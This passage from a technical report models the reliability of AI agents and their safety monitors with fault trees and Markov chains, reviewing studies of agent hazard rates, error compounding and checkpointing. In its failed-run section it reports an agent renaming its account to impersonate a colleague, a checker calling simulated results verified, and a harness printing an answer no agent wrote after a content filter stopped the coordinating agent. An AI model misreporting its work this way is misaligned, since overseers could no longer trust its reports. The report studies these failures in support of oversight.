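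Errors in the rates can easily be larger than these factors. Suppose each rate could be ten times too high or too low. If one person guessed all the rates and was consistently too optimistic, the result could be wrong by a factor of 100 for two events and 10,000 for four. Even if the errors are independent and partly cancel out, the typical factors are about 26 and 100. The analyst can also correct for order without a dynamic tree by dividing the cut set's probability by n!.

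This is a good argument for using static trees to judge whether the total risk is acceptable. It is weaker when the company is choosing between designs. Suppose two designs use the same four parts, but the failures have to come in order in only one of them. An error in a part's failure rate changes both results together, but the factor of 24 applies to only one. Static trees would leave out that factor and rate the designs as equally safe.

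Using an AND gate can also underestimate the risk if the gate's failure prevents something. For example, a priority-OR gate fails only if its left input fails first, so if its right input is an AND gate that fails too often in the model, the estimated probability of harm will be too low.

### Shortcuts that make a system look too safe

Other static shortcuts are more dangerous. The table compares them with the two safe ones, mostly using examples from earlier sections.

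| Static shortcut | Static probability of failure | Correct probability | Static error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate for "monitor breaks down, then agent does harm" | 0.0091 | 0.0045 | Too high |
| Cold backup monitor treated as always running | 0.0091 | 0.0047 | Too high |
| Engineer's chance of being late left unchanged when her deadline falls from 20 minutes to 5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | Too low |
| Second phase of a mission treated as a fresh start | 0.20 | 0.34 | Too low |
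| Two pumps treated as independent, though losing one overloads the other | 0.0000002 | 0.0002 | Too low |

The third row could apply to a company that replaces its agent with a faster one that does permanent damage in 5 minutes instead of 20.

Andrews and Tolo use a chemical plant as an example in *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)*. Two pumps share the work of cooling a pressure vessel, and either can do it alone. Each fails at a rate of 0.00002 per hour under normal load, but at 0.005 per hour when it carries the full load. Repairs take 24 hours on average for one failed pump and 48 for two.

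If the pumps were independent, as the static tree assumes, and each took 24 hours to repair, both would be down with probability 0.00000023. A four-state Markov chain that includes the overload and the slower repair gives about 0.0002, roughly 900 times as much. The cooling water also comes from a tank, which is out of action with probability 0.000024. That is about a hundred times the static tree's figure for losing both pumps, but only about a ninth of the chain's. An engineer with money to fix only the tank or the pumps would therefore choose the tank based on the static tree, when the pumps are the larger risk.

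Allowing for the overload raises the probability that the vessel loses cooling only from 0.00101 to 0.00105. Most of the risk comes from the power supply that all the cooling systems share, which fails with probability 0.001. An analyst who compared only the totals would conclude that the dependence didn't matter.

The estimated frequency of failure can also change greatly while the backup part to improve first stays the same. *An integrated modelling framework for complex systems safety analysis* examines a similar plant, with a separate set of failure rates. Dependence between parts, of the kind that comes from shared loads or maintenance, raises the frequency of a total loss of cooling from 0.08 to 0.25 per million hours. It triples how often the main cooling system fails and leaves the backups as they were. With or without the dependence, about 99 per cent of total losses involve a failure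 of the computer that should switch the backups on, so the computer remains the first of the backup parts to improve. Allowing for wear in two of the main system's parts, without any dependence, changes the total by only 3 per cent.

### Adding dependence only where it is needed

Dynamic and dependent tree theory, or D2T2, is the method of Tolo and Andrews introduced with the fuel tank. They developed it after discussions with companies in aviation, nuclear power and railways, which wanted to keep their existing fault trees. A small Markov chain or Petri net gives the joint probabilities for each group of dependent events. The remaining steps combine these with the rest of the tree:

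1. Simplify the fault tree and convert it to a binary decision diagram.
2. For each path to failure, multiply the probabilities of the independent events by the joint probability for each group.
3. Add up the paths.

Basgöze and colleagues use a modularization in which each module has to be a complete branch. If two dependent events are on opposite sides of the tree, the smallest branch that contains both is the whole tree. In D2T2, the small model contains only the dependent events, however far apart they are.

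Suppose a company runs a database agent and an email agent, each with its own monitor. Harm passes unseen if an agent makes a serious error while its monitor is down. Each agent errs in 20 per cent of jobs, and each monitor is down in 10 per cent. Because the monitors run the same model, both are down in 5 per cent of jobs, not the 1 per cent that independence would imply. The diagram then has three kinds of path to failure:

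- Both monitors are down and at least one agent errs: 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018.
- Only the database agent's monitor is down, and that agent errs: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010.
- Only the email agent's monitor is down, and that agent errs: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.010.

The total probability of unseen harm from at least one agent is 0.038, slightly less than the 0.0396 for independent monitors, because the breakdowns fall in fewer jobs. But the probability of unseen harm from both agents in the same job is 0.002 instead of 0.0004. The dependence matters a lot to a company that could cope with one such failure but not two.

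D2T2 has no special gates, so it avoids the disputes over what those gates mean, but the analyst has to specify the behaviour in the small model instead. The final sum depends only on which events have occurred, so the small model also has to represent their order, for example with a state called "monitor down before the harm".

The 2025 version by Tolo and Andrews extends the method from single parts to subsystems and whole fault trees. For example, a backup line of ten parts might start only when a main line of ten parts fails. Tracking every part would involve over a million combinations of working and failed parts. Tolo and Andrews first solve each line's fault tree at a series of times to get the line's failure probability Q and failure frequency W. They convert these into a failure rate, W/(1 − Q), and a repair rate, W/Q. They then model each line as either working or failed, so the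 pair has only four combinations.

The simplification puts a line that needs a five-minute restart and one that needs a week of repairs in the same "failed" state, with an average repair rate. The formula for converting a changing failure rate into failure times also needs correction, because it treats the rate at each moment as if it had applied since the start. For a rate that rises steadily from zero, this would imply that half of all lines never fail. The error is small if failure during the job is unlikely.

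Tolo and Andrews present the examples in their 2025 paper in symbols, without failure probabilities or computing times. Their general claim that the method can handle any type of dependency is therefore supported by how the method is constructed, not by a test. The best evidence that the method keeps models small comes from *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*, a tutorial by Andrews and Tolo on the chemical plant. Simplification reduces the plant's fault tree from 19 basic events and 10 gates to 5 basic events and 4 gates, and from 34 minimal cut sets to 5.

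### What the extra detail costs

Modeling each dependency takes data that a static tree doesn't need. For the pumps, that data is the failure rate under full load, which the plant can observe only while one pump is broken. The pumps are more important than the tank only if full load multiplies the failure rate by more than about 26. In the example it multiplies it by 250, but if the true full-load rate were a tenth of the stated one, the pumps and the tank would be about equally important. Andrews and Tolo acknowledge that a lack of good data is an even greater problem for dependencies than for single parts.

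Computing time depends on how much of the system is interdependent. D2T2 has to follow every path through the decision diagram separately, whereas the usual method visits each node once. A gate that fails when 10 of its 20 inputs fail has a diagram with 110 nodes, but 184,756 paths lead to failure. If all 20 inputs depend on each other, the analyst also needs a joint probability for each of about a million combinations of working and failed inputs. A company whose agents all share one reviewer and one server may gain little from D2T2, because nearly everything belongs to the same dependent group.

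The models are also harder to review. Andrews and Tolo argue that keeping the fault tree helps engineers and regulators check the analysis. That is true of the tree itself, but someone also has to check the small models. In both their paper and their tutorial, they put the probability of losing both pumps at 0.0017, about eight times the 0.0002 that follows from the stated rates. They also make a mistake in the static arithmetic, giving 0.60 for an OR gate over seven faults whose probabilities add up to only 0.15. A reviewer can find that mistake with a calculator, but has to solve a Markov chain to find the one in the pump probability. These errors help explain why the total they give for the plant is 0.0021, about twice the recalculated figure.

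### Bounding the answer first

There is little evidence on how often the extra work pays off. Few studies solve the same system both ways, and their results vary widely. In the comparisons described earlier, the static figure ranged from almost right to about 3.5 times too high, while in the second cooling plant it was three times too low. These studies compare probabilities, not the decisions people made with them, and none of them involves an AI agent. That is too little to support a general rule, but an analyst can test each case:

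1. Write down the decision and the number that would change it.
2. Calculate a static upper bound, with the worst plausible assumption wherever timing or dependence matters.
3. Calculate a static lower bound with the best plausible assumptions.
4. Build a dynamic model only if the two bounds lead to different decisions, and include only the parts that cause the difference.

If the pumps fail independently, the probability that both are down is 0.00000023, which is the lower bound. The upper bound assumes that the first failure always brings down the other pump immediately. First failures occur at a rate of 0.00004 per hour, and a double failure takes 48 hours to repair, so the probability that both pumps are down is at most 0.0019. The total for the vessel lies between 0.0010 and 0.0014. If the plant's limit is 0.002, the static tree is enough. But the tank's 0.000024 lies between the two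 bounds for the pumps, so an engineer deciding whether to improve the tank or the pumps needs the four-state chain.

When comparing two designs, the analyst should check that one design's worst case is better than the other's best case. A design that does better under both sets of assumptions might still do worse somewhere in between.

The same test works for the agent and its monitor. Suppose the agent's hazard rate may rise up to tenfold when the monitor is down. With no rise, the probability of unseen harm is 0.0045. Assuming the tenfold rate for all ten hours gives an upper bound of 0.095 × 0.632, or 0.060. A company that can accept 0.1 can go ahead, and one that can accept only 0.001 has to change the design, so neither needs a dynamic model. A company with a limit of 0.02 does need one, because its limit falls between the two bounds. The dynamic calculation gives 0.034 for a tenfold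 rise, which is over the limit.

The upper bound depends on someone knowing that the rise is at most tenfold. If nobody can set such a limit, a dynamic tree won't help, because it needs the same number as an input. The company would do better to spend the money measuring how its agent behaves when the monitor is off.

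## Error compounding and recovery in agent runs, 2025 and 2026

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, and its task succeeds only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the chance of success after N steps is 0.99ᴺ, which falls below one half at 69 steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this calculation as a baseline and warn that real runs may do much better or much worse. An agent can notice a mistake, correct it and still complete the task, or it can miss the mistake and make more by building on it. A dynamic model needs rates for both recovery and further error, and several research groups tried to measure them in 2025 and 2026.

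### A half-life for agents

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, plots each agent's success rate against the time a human needs for the same task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's early 2025 data, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human 59 minutes and 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks. These lengths are the agent's 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons.

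Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explained the decline by a constant hazard rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough to the measured 15, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in a row, and that agents are bad at recovering when one goes wrong.

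Humans did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord puts the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at 6.25 per cent. But 12 hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the prediction should be 0.4 per cent, and the gap is much wider than he says.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to the METR data. The shape parameter of a Weibull curve is 1 if the hazard is constant and less than 1 if it falls over time. Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton's estimates were about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his proposal in a 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

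The two curves give quite different success rates. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour completes a four-hour task 6 per cent of the time under a constant hazard and 16 per cent of the time under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7. On tasks shorter than an hour, the constant hazard gives the higher success rate. A company that needs 99 per cent reliability could give the agent tasks of up to 52 seconds under a constant hazard, but only about 9 seconds under the Weibull curve.

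### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them can make a constant hazard look like a falling one, so a falling curve of this kind doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gets safer as it works. Ord had raised this problem himself in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per hour, and the other half are hard, with a rate of 2 per hour. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 82 per cent of the easy ones and 14 per cent of the hard ones, which averages 48 per cent. The average is 34 per cent on two-hour tasks and 22 per cent on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 48 per cent at one hour would give 23 per cent at two hours and 5 per cent at four. The average success rate in this example falls more slowly, even though the hazard is constant within each task, because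 nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

Zhao shows how far this problem goes. METR summarises an agent's results with the curve

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets the steepness. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies a hazard that follows the same pattern in all tasks. The pattern has a shape k. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Zhao proves that any k equal to or greater than β can produce METR's curve exactly, given a suitable mixture of easy and hard tasks. Hamilton's Weibull fits have the same limitation, since a fitted shape of 0.7 shows only that k is at least 0.7.

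The curves are identical, so data from more tasks couldn't separate them. The curve can rule out a falling hazard if it is steep enough, with an 80 per cent horizon at least a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 15 and 59 minutes put it almost exactly on this boundary.

### The doubling test

Running the same task twice provides the missing information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.82² and 0.14², or 34 per cent. One run of a two-hour task has the same chance of success because the hazard is constant for each kind of task, so an agent is as likely to fail in two separate hours as in two consecutive ones.

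If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is more dangerous than the first, and two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run. If it falls, they are more dangerous. Zhao turns this into an equation. A task of difficulty Z gives a success probability of e^(−ZH(t)), where H(t) is the hazard added up over the task and is proportional to tᵏ. Two successes have probability e^(−2ZH(t)), and doubling H has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average:

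P(two runs of length t both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

An analyst can find the task length at which one run is as likely to succeed as two runs of length t are to both succeed. If that length is less than 2t, the hazard rises. The table uses a METR curve with β = 0.8 and tasks at the 50 per cent horizon.

| Hazard within each task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed | Equivalent length for one run |
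|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 2.4 times as long |
| Constant | 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 | Twice as long |
| Rising | 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.4 times as long |

The differences are small, so the test needs many tasks. It also works in at least one direction when H doesn't follow an exact power law. If the average hazard never increases over a task, the equivalent length is at least double.

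Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases of run-level data, which contain 41,629 and 24,008 runs. None of the main analyses gave a 95 per cent interval that clearly indicated a falling hazard for any model. Several indicated a rising hazard, especially for the frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 100 minutes. The table counts the frontier models whose entire interval indicates a rising hazard.

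| Data used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

For the frontier models in the newer release, the median estimate of 1/k is about 0.52. Succeeding twice on a one-hour task is then about as likely as succeeding once on an 86-minute task. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. That length is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. This agrees with Zhao's estimates, but it comes from the same runs.

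The result assumes, among other things, that runs of the same task are independent and that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A server fault that spoils several runs at once makes them agree more often, which looks like a rising hazard, so Zhao separated pairs from different batches. A direct check found no sign of extra correlation within batches, although it would usually miss a correlation of 0.1. In the newer release, only a correlation of at least 0.26 would bring any frontier model's estimate back to a constant hazard.

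The weakest assumption behind the result is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans, the test gives a k above 1 even when nothing changes during a run. Zhao says the data fit both explanations, and proposes giving agents the same task cut off at several points, with repeated runs of each version.

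Ord's retraction therefore seems premature. The curves don't establish that the hazard falls, and the repeated runs suggest that it may rise. They don't show that it is constant either, and an analyst who needs a single hazard rate should try both a constant and a rising one.

### Ten models on short and long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. They ran each task three times with each of two agent programs, 23,392 runs in total. With the simpler program, the mean success rate was 76.3 per cent on short tasks (up to 5 minutes for a human), 59.8 per cent on medium ones, 50.5 per cent on long ones (30 to 120 minutes) and 52.1 per cent on very long ones.

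The kind of work mattered more than these averages suggest. In software, agents completed an average share of 0.90 of the work on short tasks but only 0.44 on very long ones. In document processing, the average hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

Khanal and colleagues argue that errors are correlated across steps, so a confused agent tends to stay confused. They treat a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. If steps were independent, a model that succeeds on short tasks with probability p would succeed on medium tasks with probability p² and on long ones with probability p⁴. That predicts a 33 per cent success rate for Qwen3 30B on long tasks, but the actual rate was 22 per cent. For Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, the predicted rate was 29 per cent and the actual rate was 12 per cent.

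The case is weaker when the rule is applied to all ten models, because eight of them do better than p⁴ on long tasks. Mistral Nemo is one of the eight, with 12 per cent against a prediction of 8 per cent. The factor of four is also doubtful, because a long task takes a human at least six times as long as a short one. With a factor of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19 per cent, and that model also does better than independent steps would imply.

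Correlation between errors wouldn't necessarily make the success rate fall faster. If the overall error rate per step stays the same, clustered errors affect fewer runs and leave more runs without any error. A faster decline requires another condition, such as harder later steps or agents that can correct one mistake but not three in a row.

Khanal and colleagues also report that some models fail earlier on longer tasks. The share of runs that stopped before completing the first subtask rose from 1 per cent on short tasks to 25 per cent on very long ones for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2 to 11 per cent for DeepSeek V3. They call this a direct fingerprint of correlated errors, but the same pattern would appear if longer tasks had harder first subtasks.

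Two studies provide better evidence. In the experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, described earlier, putting wrong answers into a model's context lowered its later accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite another study in which an unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too, with the model and task held fixed. They give more weight to these two results than to simple comparisons, such as the finding that GPT-4's edits in one coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after a failed edit. Some of that drop may come from files that were hard to edit in the first place, which is the same problem as mixing easy and hard tasks in one curve.

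### Fitting a Markov chain to agent logs

A company that wants to model its own agent could estimate the rates from its logs. Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, describe a program called TraceToChain that does this in five stages:

1. Describe each logged step by a few features, such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code.
2. Group similar steps into states such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry". The program chooses the number of groups that separates the steps best.
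3. Add two final states, success and failure, which a run never leaves.
4. Count the moves between states and turn the counts into probabilities, after adding one to every count so that a move missing from the logs doesn't get a probability of zero.
5. Test whether the resulting chain fits.

Suppose there are six ordinary states and two outcomes, and the logs contain 40 retries, three of which led directly to failure. Adding one to the count for each state and outcome gives an estimated probability of failure after a retry of (3 + 1)/(40 + 8), or 0.083. With so few retries, the estimate is rough, and the program reports an interval around it.

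The company can use the finished chain to estimate how a change to the agent would affect its chance of success. Suppose a working agent succeeds at its next step with probability 0.10, fails with probability 0.02, gets stuck on a broken tool with probability 0.08, and otherwise keeps working. A stuck agent returns to work with probability 0.40, fails with probability 0.10, and otherwise stays stuck. An agent that starts out working then has a 0.74 chance of eventual success. If a fallback tool raises the stuck agent's probability of returning to work to 0.45 and lowers its probability of failing to 0.05, the chance of eventual success rises to 0.78. The company can use this difference to decide whether the fallback tool is worth testing.

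Such answers are reliable only if the next move depends on the present state alone. TraceToChain checks this in two ways. It tests whether including the previous state would improve the predictions enough to justify a larger model, and it compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps to success. It accepts a chain only if the chain passes both checks. In tests on 15 sets of artificial logs in which the next move also depended on earlier states, every set passed the step-count check but failed the previous-state check.

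Even the memory check tests only one extra step back. If an error at step 12 makes errors more likely at step 200, the program may not detect this unless the state records whether the agent has made an error. The timing check uses only successful runs, so it can't show by itself that the chain's failure rate is wrong.

Tran-Truong and Le validated the program on artificial logs generated from Markov chains. For each of seven agent designs, they generated 400 logs, fitted a chain to half of them and tested it on the other half. For any limit up to 50 steps, the predicted chance of success was within 0.053 of the observed share. This shows that the program can recover a Markov chain from noisy logs when there is one, but Tran-Truong and Le acknowledge that it doesn't prove that real agents behave this way. They have not yet tested the program on real benchmark runs, because it needs a consistent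 description of every step.

METR's repeated runs suggest that a single chain for all tasks would fit real data poorly. Such a chain gives every run the same independent chance of success, so the probability that both of two runs succeed is the square of that chance. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that repeated runs of a METR task all succeed or all fail in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if they were independent. To capture this agreement, an analyst would need separate chains for easy and hard tasks, and enough logs to fit each one.

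### Errors in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues studied real logs from 95 failed runs of six systems in which several agents share a task, mostly answering questions using web searches and code. For each run, they recorded where the fatal error entered, how it spread, and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

The paper introduces the problem with a run from a simulated software company. An agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is. It renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else, and spends the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

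Errors entered early in the 95 runs. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 runs, the median entry point was 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67 per cent of the run. Most errors began as a wrong decision or an invented fact that stayed in the agents' plans and notes.

| What happened in the 95 failed runs | Runs |
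|---|---|
| The log contained evidence against the error before the failure | 68 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 |
| An agent, tool or checker noticed that something was wrong | 29 |
| Some response followed, usually a new plan or a retry | 34 |
| The response removed part of the error | 4 |
| The response removed the whole error | 0 |

In 41 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence, the evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 others, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checker noted that some distances were only simulated but still reported the result as verified. When agents did respond, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so they returned to the same loop.

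Claude, a language model, did all the annotation, with a separate instance reading each run. Wang and colleagues reported no human check of the results, but they did compare the model's entry points with human labels for the 88 runs. Those labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is slightly different from the entry point. The two were within one step in 59 per cent of runs, and the model's entry point was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. The comparison is decent support for the claim that errors enter early, but it does not check the figures for evidence and response.

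The zero in the last row is very weak evidence of how often agents recover. Wang and colleagues chose runs that had failed and traced an error that led to the failure in each one. If an agent had completely corrected that error, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Even these failed runs show signs of recovery. When the model placed the fatal error later than the human label did, the agents had usually repaired the labelled error and then failed because of another one. To estimate a recovery rate, researchers would need to follow errors in successful runs as well.

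### Clean, contaminated and failed

Wang and colleagues use a three-state Markov chain to show why recovery matters. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. They set q to 0.03 and b to 0.05 for illustration, without fitting them to data.

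The chance of reaching step 100 without failure depends strongly on r. Wang and colleagues report the results for r = 0 and r = 0.25, and the other rows are calculated from the same chain.

| Chance of recovery per step, r | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

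The first small improvements in r help most. Raising r from 0 to 0.05 nearly triples the chance of survival, about as much as halving the error rate q would without any recovery. As with the repair crew and the draining battery, the outcome depends on whether recovery or failure comes first. Once a run is contaminated, it fails before it recovers with probability b/(r + b), which is 1 if r is 0, one half if r is 0.05, and one sixth if r is 0.25.

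This chain also shows how misleading a sample of failed runs can be. With r at 0.25, agents recover from five out of six errors, but the last error in every failed run goes uncorrected.

The hazard of failure rises during a run even though q, r and b never change. A run can't fail at its first step because it starts clean and must become contaminated before it can fail. Without recovery, the hazard is about 0.011 at step 11, 0.025 at step 51 and 0.028 at step 101, and it levels off at 0.03. A delay between an error and its consequences is therefore enough to produce a rising hazard like Zhao's, even if agents don't get worse as they work. With r at 0.25, the hazard levels off much sooner, at about 0.005, so over a long run it would look almost constant, as Ord first proposed.

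### Gates and repair transitions for an agent

One literature search found no published dynamic fault tree or dynamic event tree of a language-model agent, which is weak evidence that none exists. The closest work is TraceToChain, which provides a chain but no tree. Tran-Truong and Le plan to connect it to Storm, which already solves dynamic fault trees.

The three-state model is easy to draw as a BDMP, a fault tree with a small Markov chain at each leaf. An AND gate joins two leaves, "error present" and "damage becomes permanent". The error leaf fails at rate q and is repaired at rate r. A trigger keeps the damage leaf idle until there is an error. A dynamic fault tree without repair can represent only the first row of the table, so for an agent with r = 0.25 it would give a survival probability of 0.11 instead of 0.64.

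An analyst can also model unused evidence by adding a separate checker that reads what the agents ignored, and giving it a probability of failure on demand. Wang and colleagues judged that such a checker would have reached the error in 74 per cent of the failed runs, though they didn't rerun any of them with a checker in place.

Other failures in these logs are ordinary component failures. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A functional dependency can represent the crash of the coordinating agent, with the filter as the trigger and the agent as the dependent event. These crashes are also easy to count, because Wang and colleagues found them with a plain text search.

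Repair transitions are harder to justify, because most of the responses in the failed runs left the false belief in place. The analyst should not count those responses as repairs. Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. The recovery rate also depends on the kind of error. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents reported an explicit error message in 91 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 per cent. The analyst should therefore probably split the contaminated state in two, with a higher recovery rate for obvious errors than for plausible ones.

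Evaluating a gate that depends on order requires knowing when an error occurred, and the logs may give the wrong time. Suppose an error enters a 100-step run at step 18 and becomes visible at step 85, and the monitor breaks down at step 50. A priority-AND gate that requires the monitor to break down first will fail if the analyst uses step 85 as the time of the error, but not if the analyst uses step 18. The right answer depends on whether the monitor could have recognised the error between steps 18 and 50, which can't be determined from either timestamp.

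The published rates also use different units of time. Ord and Zhao measure hazard per minute of human work, TraceToChain uses steps, and Wang and colleagues give positions as a share of the run. An analyst can't convert one into another without knowing the task. According to Khanal and colleagues, a document task that takes a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. For an agent with a half-life of one hour and a task of 50 minutes, the chance of failure per call is about 9 per cent if the task takes 6 calls and 3 per cent if it takes 20. A monitor's breakdown rate is per hour of real time. To put all these events in one tree, a company would have to record human time, tool calls and real time for the same runs.

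## Open-ended actions and missing simulators, 2025 and 2026

The dynamic event tree for the fuel tank had only five branches because the valve could either close or stick and the operator had a few possible delays. An agent has many more options, and it chooses again at every step. Twenty splits with two outcomes each give 1,048,576 paths. Fifty steps with five plausible actions at each give 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10³⁴. No computer could run them all, so the analyst has to leave out nearly the whole tree. To run the remaining branches, the analyst needs a simulator they can save, copy and trust. For an agent, that simulator has to include the files, services and people the agent deals with.

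### Pruning the tree

With a probability cut-off, the program drops any branch whose probability falls below a set level. Suppose an agent takes its usual action with probability 0.99 at each of fifty steps, and four unusual actions share the remaining 0.01 equally. With a cut-off of one in a million, the program keeps the path with no unusual action, 200 paths with one and 19,600 paths with two. Together these paths cover 98.6 per cent of the probability. The dropped paths make up the other 1.4 per cent, which is the most they could add to the chance of harm.

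If all five actions are equally likely, every path has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million, by the ninth step, so the program drops them all. The discarded probability is then 1, and if harm can occur only after that step, the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 1. A lower cut-off only delays this, because every complete path has the same probability, about 10⁻³⁵, and a cut-off low enough to keep one of them keeps them all.

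Merging is another way to reduce the number of branches. When two copies reach the same state, the program adds their probabilities and continues only one of them. Suppose the analyst describes the state by whether the agent has write access, whether a backup exists and whether the customer records are intact. There are then eight possible states, so the program never has to continue more than eight branches from any step.

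The saving is very large, but the method is valid only if copies in the same state have the same chances of each later outcome. Two copies with identical files and permissions may have different text in their contexts. Suppose half of the copies in one state have read a note saying that the database is live, and the other half haven't. Those that read the note each delete the records with probability 0.001, and the others with probability 0.2. The average is about 0.10, but a program that continues only one copy will estimate either 0.001 or 0.2.

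Random sampling doesn't need a cut-off or merging. As with the fuel tank, extra branches don't by themselves require more runs. The analyst can also read the harmful runs to see what went wrong. If harm is rare, the program can guide the sampling by importance splitting, which copies the runs that get close to failure. But closeness to failure is hard to score, because an agent that is about to delete the wrong table may look the same as one that is about to delete the right one.

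### Where to branch

The size of the tree also depends on what counts as a branch. The finest choice is the token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces at each step. Branching at every token would be very wasteful. An email with 100 places where either of two words would fit has about 10³⁰ versions, nearly all with the same meaning.

Tool calls are more practical because the logs already record them. *Planarian* (2026), a system that saves and restores agents' state, takes snapshots between tool calls. However, the same call can be harmless or disastrous depending on its details, such as which table the agent deletes. Changes of plan are rarer and often matter more, but a log may not mark them, so someone has to read the run and decide where the plan changed.

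Splitting only at effects on outside systems gives the smallest tree. Wang and colleagues counted these effects in the run where an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only the renaming and its misdirected message changed outside systems. If each split has five options, a tree that splits at those two actions has 25 paths, while one that splits at all 98 has about 3 × 10⁶⁸.

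An analyst could therefore group actions only by whether they change permissions, data or outside systems. In this run, the grouping would pick out both changes but miss the false belief that kept the agent waiting for a reply, because the belief changed none of the three. This seems to be typical. Wang and colleagues traced 71 of the 95 failed runs to an original error in the agents' goals, plans, evidence or memory, and only two to an error in files, databases or outside services.

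The grouping is therefore a better guide to where to split than to which branches to merge. The analyst can save the run just before each outside effect and continue many copies from that point, each with its full context. Before merging two saved states, the analyst should continue both many times and compare how often they end in harm. A hundred continuations from each state would easily distinguish a harm probability of 0.2 from one of 0.001. An 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 0.002 from 0.001 would require about 23,000 continuations from each.

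### Saving and copying a run

Several groups published software in 2026 that can save an agent's run and resume it from that point. Most of this software is meant to help agents recover, explore alternatives or learn, but a dynamic event tree needs the same operations.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and working folder each time the model makes a decision. An agent that is making no progress can choose an earlier point. The program then restores the context and folder from that point and adds a summary of the failed attempt to the context. In one test, an agent had to repair an astronomy library without altering six deliberately damaged image files. It ran a command with the wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. It then went back to just before that command, keeping its repairs to the library, and used the right setting.

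They tested the method with the model GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks and removed one part of it at a time.

| What the program restores or adds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, the agent carries on | 62.2% |
| Files, context and a summary of failed attempts | 87.8% |
| Files and summary, but not context | 65.9% |
| Context and summary, but not files | 43.9% |
| Files and context, without a summary | 51.2% |

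Restoring the context without the files was worse than not going back at all, probably because the agent's record of its work no longer matched the files. A dynamic event tree would have to save the context and the files at the same moment. It would also have to leave out the summary, even though the summary helps the agent succeed, because a copy that has been warned about a mistake can't show how often the original agent would have made it. *Planarian* has the same drawback, since it restores the environment but lets the agent remember its failed attempts.

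Zhuang and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a single split in an event tree. They took 50 runs that had failed repeatedly and made two identical copies of each. Of the copies that simply carried on, 8 per cent recovered, compared with 30 per cent of those that could rewind.

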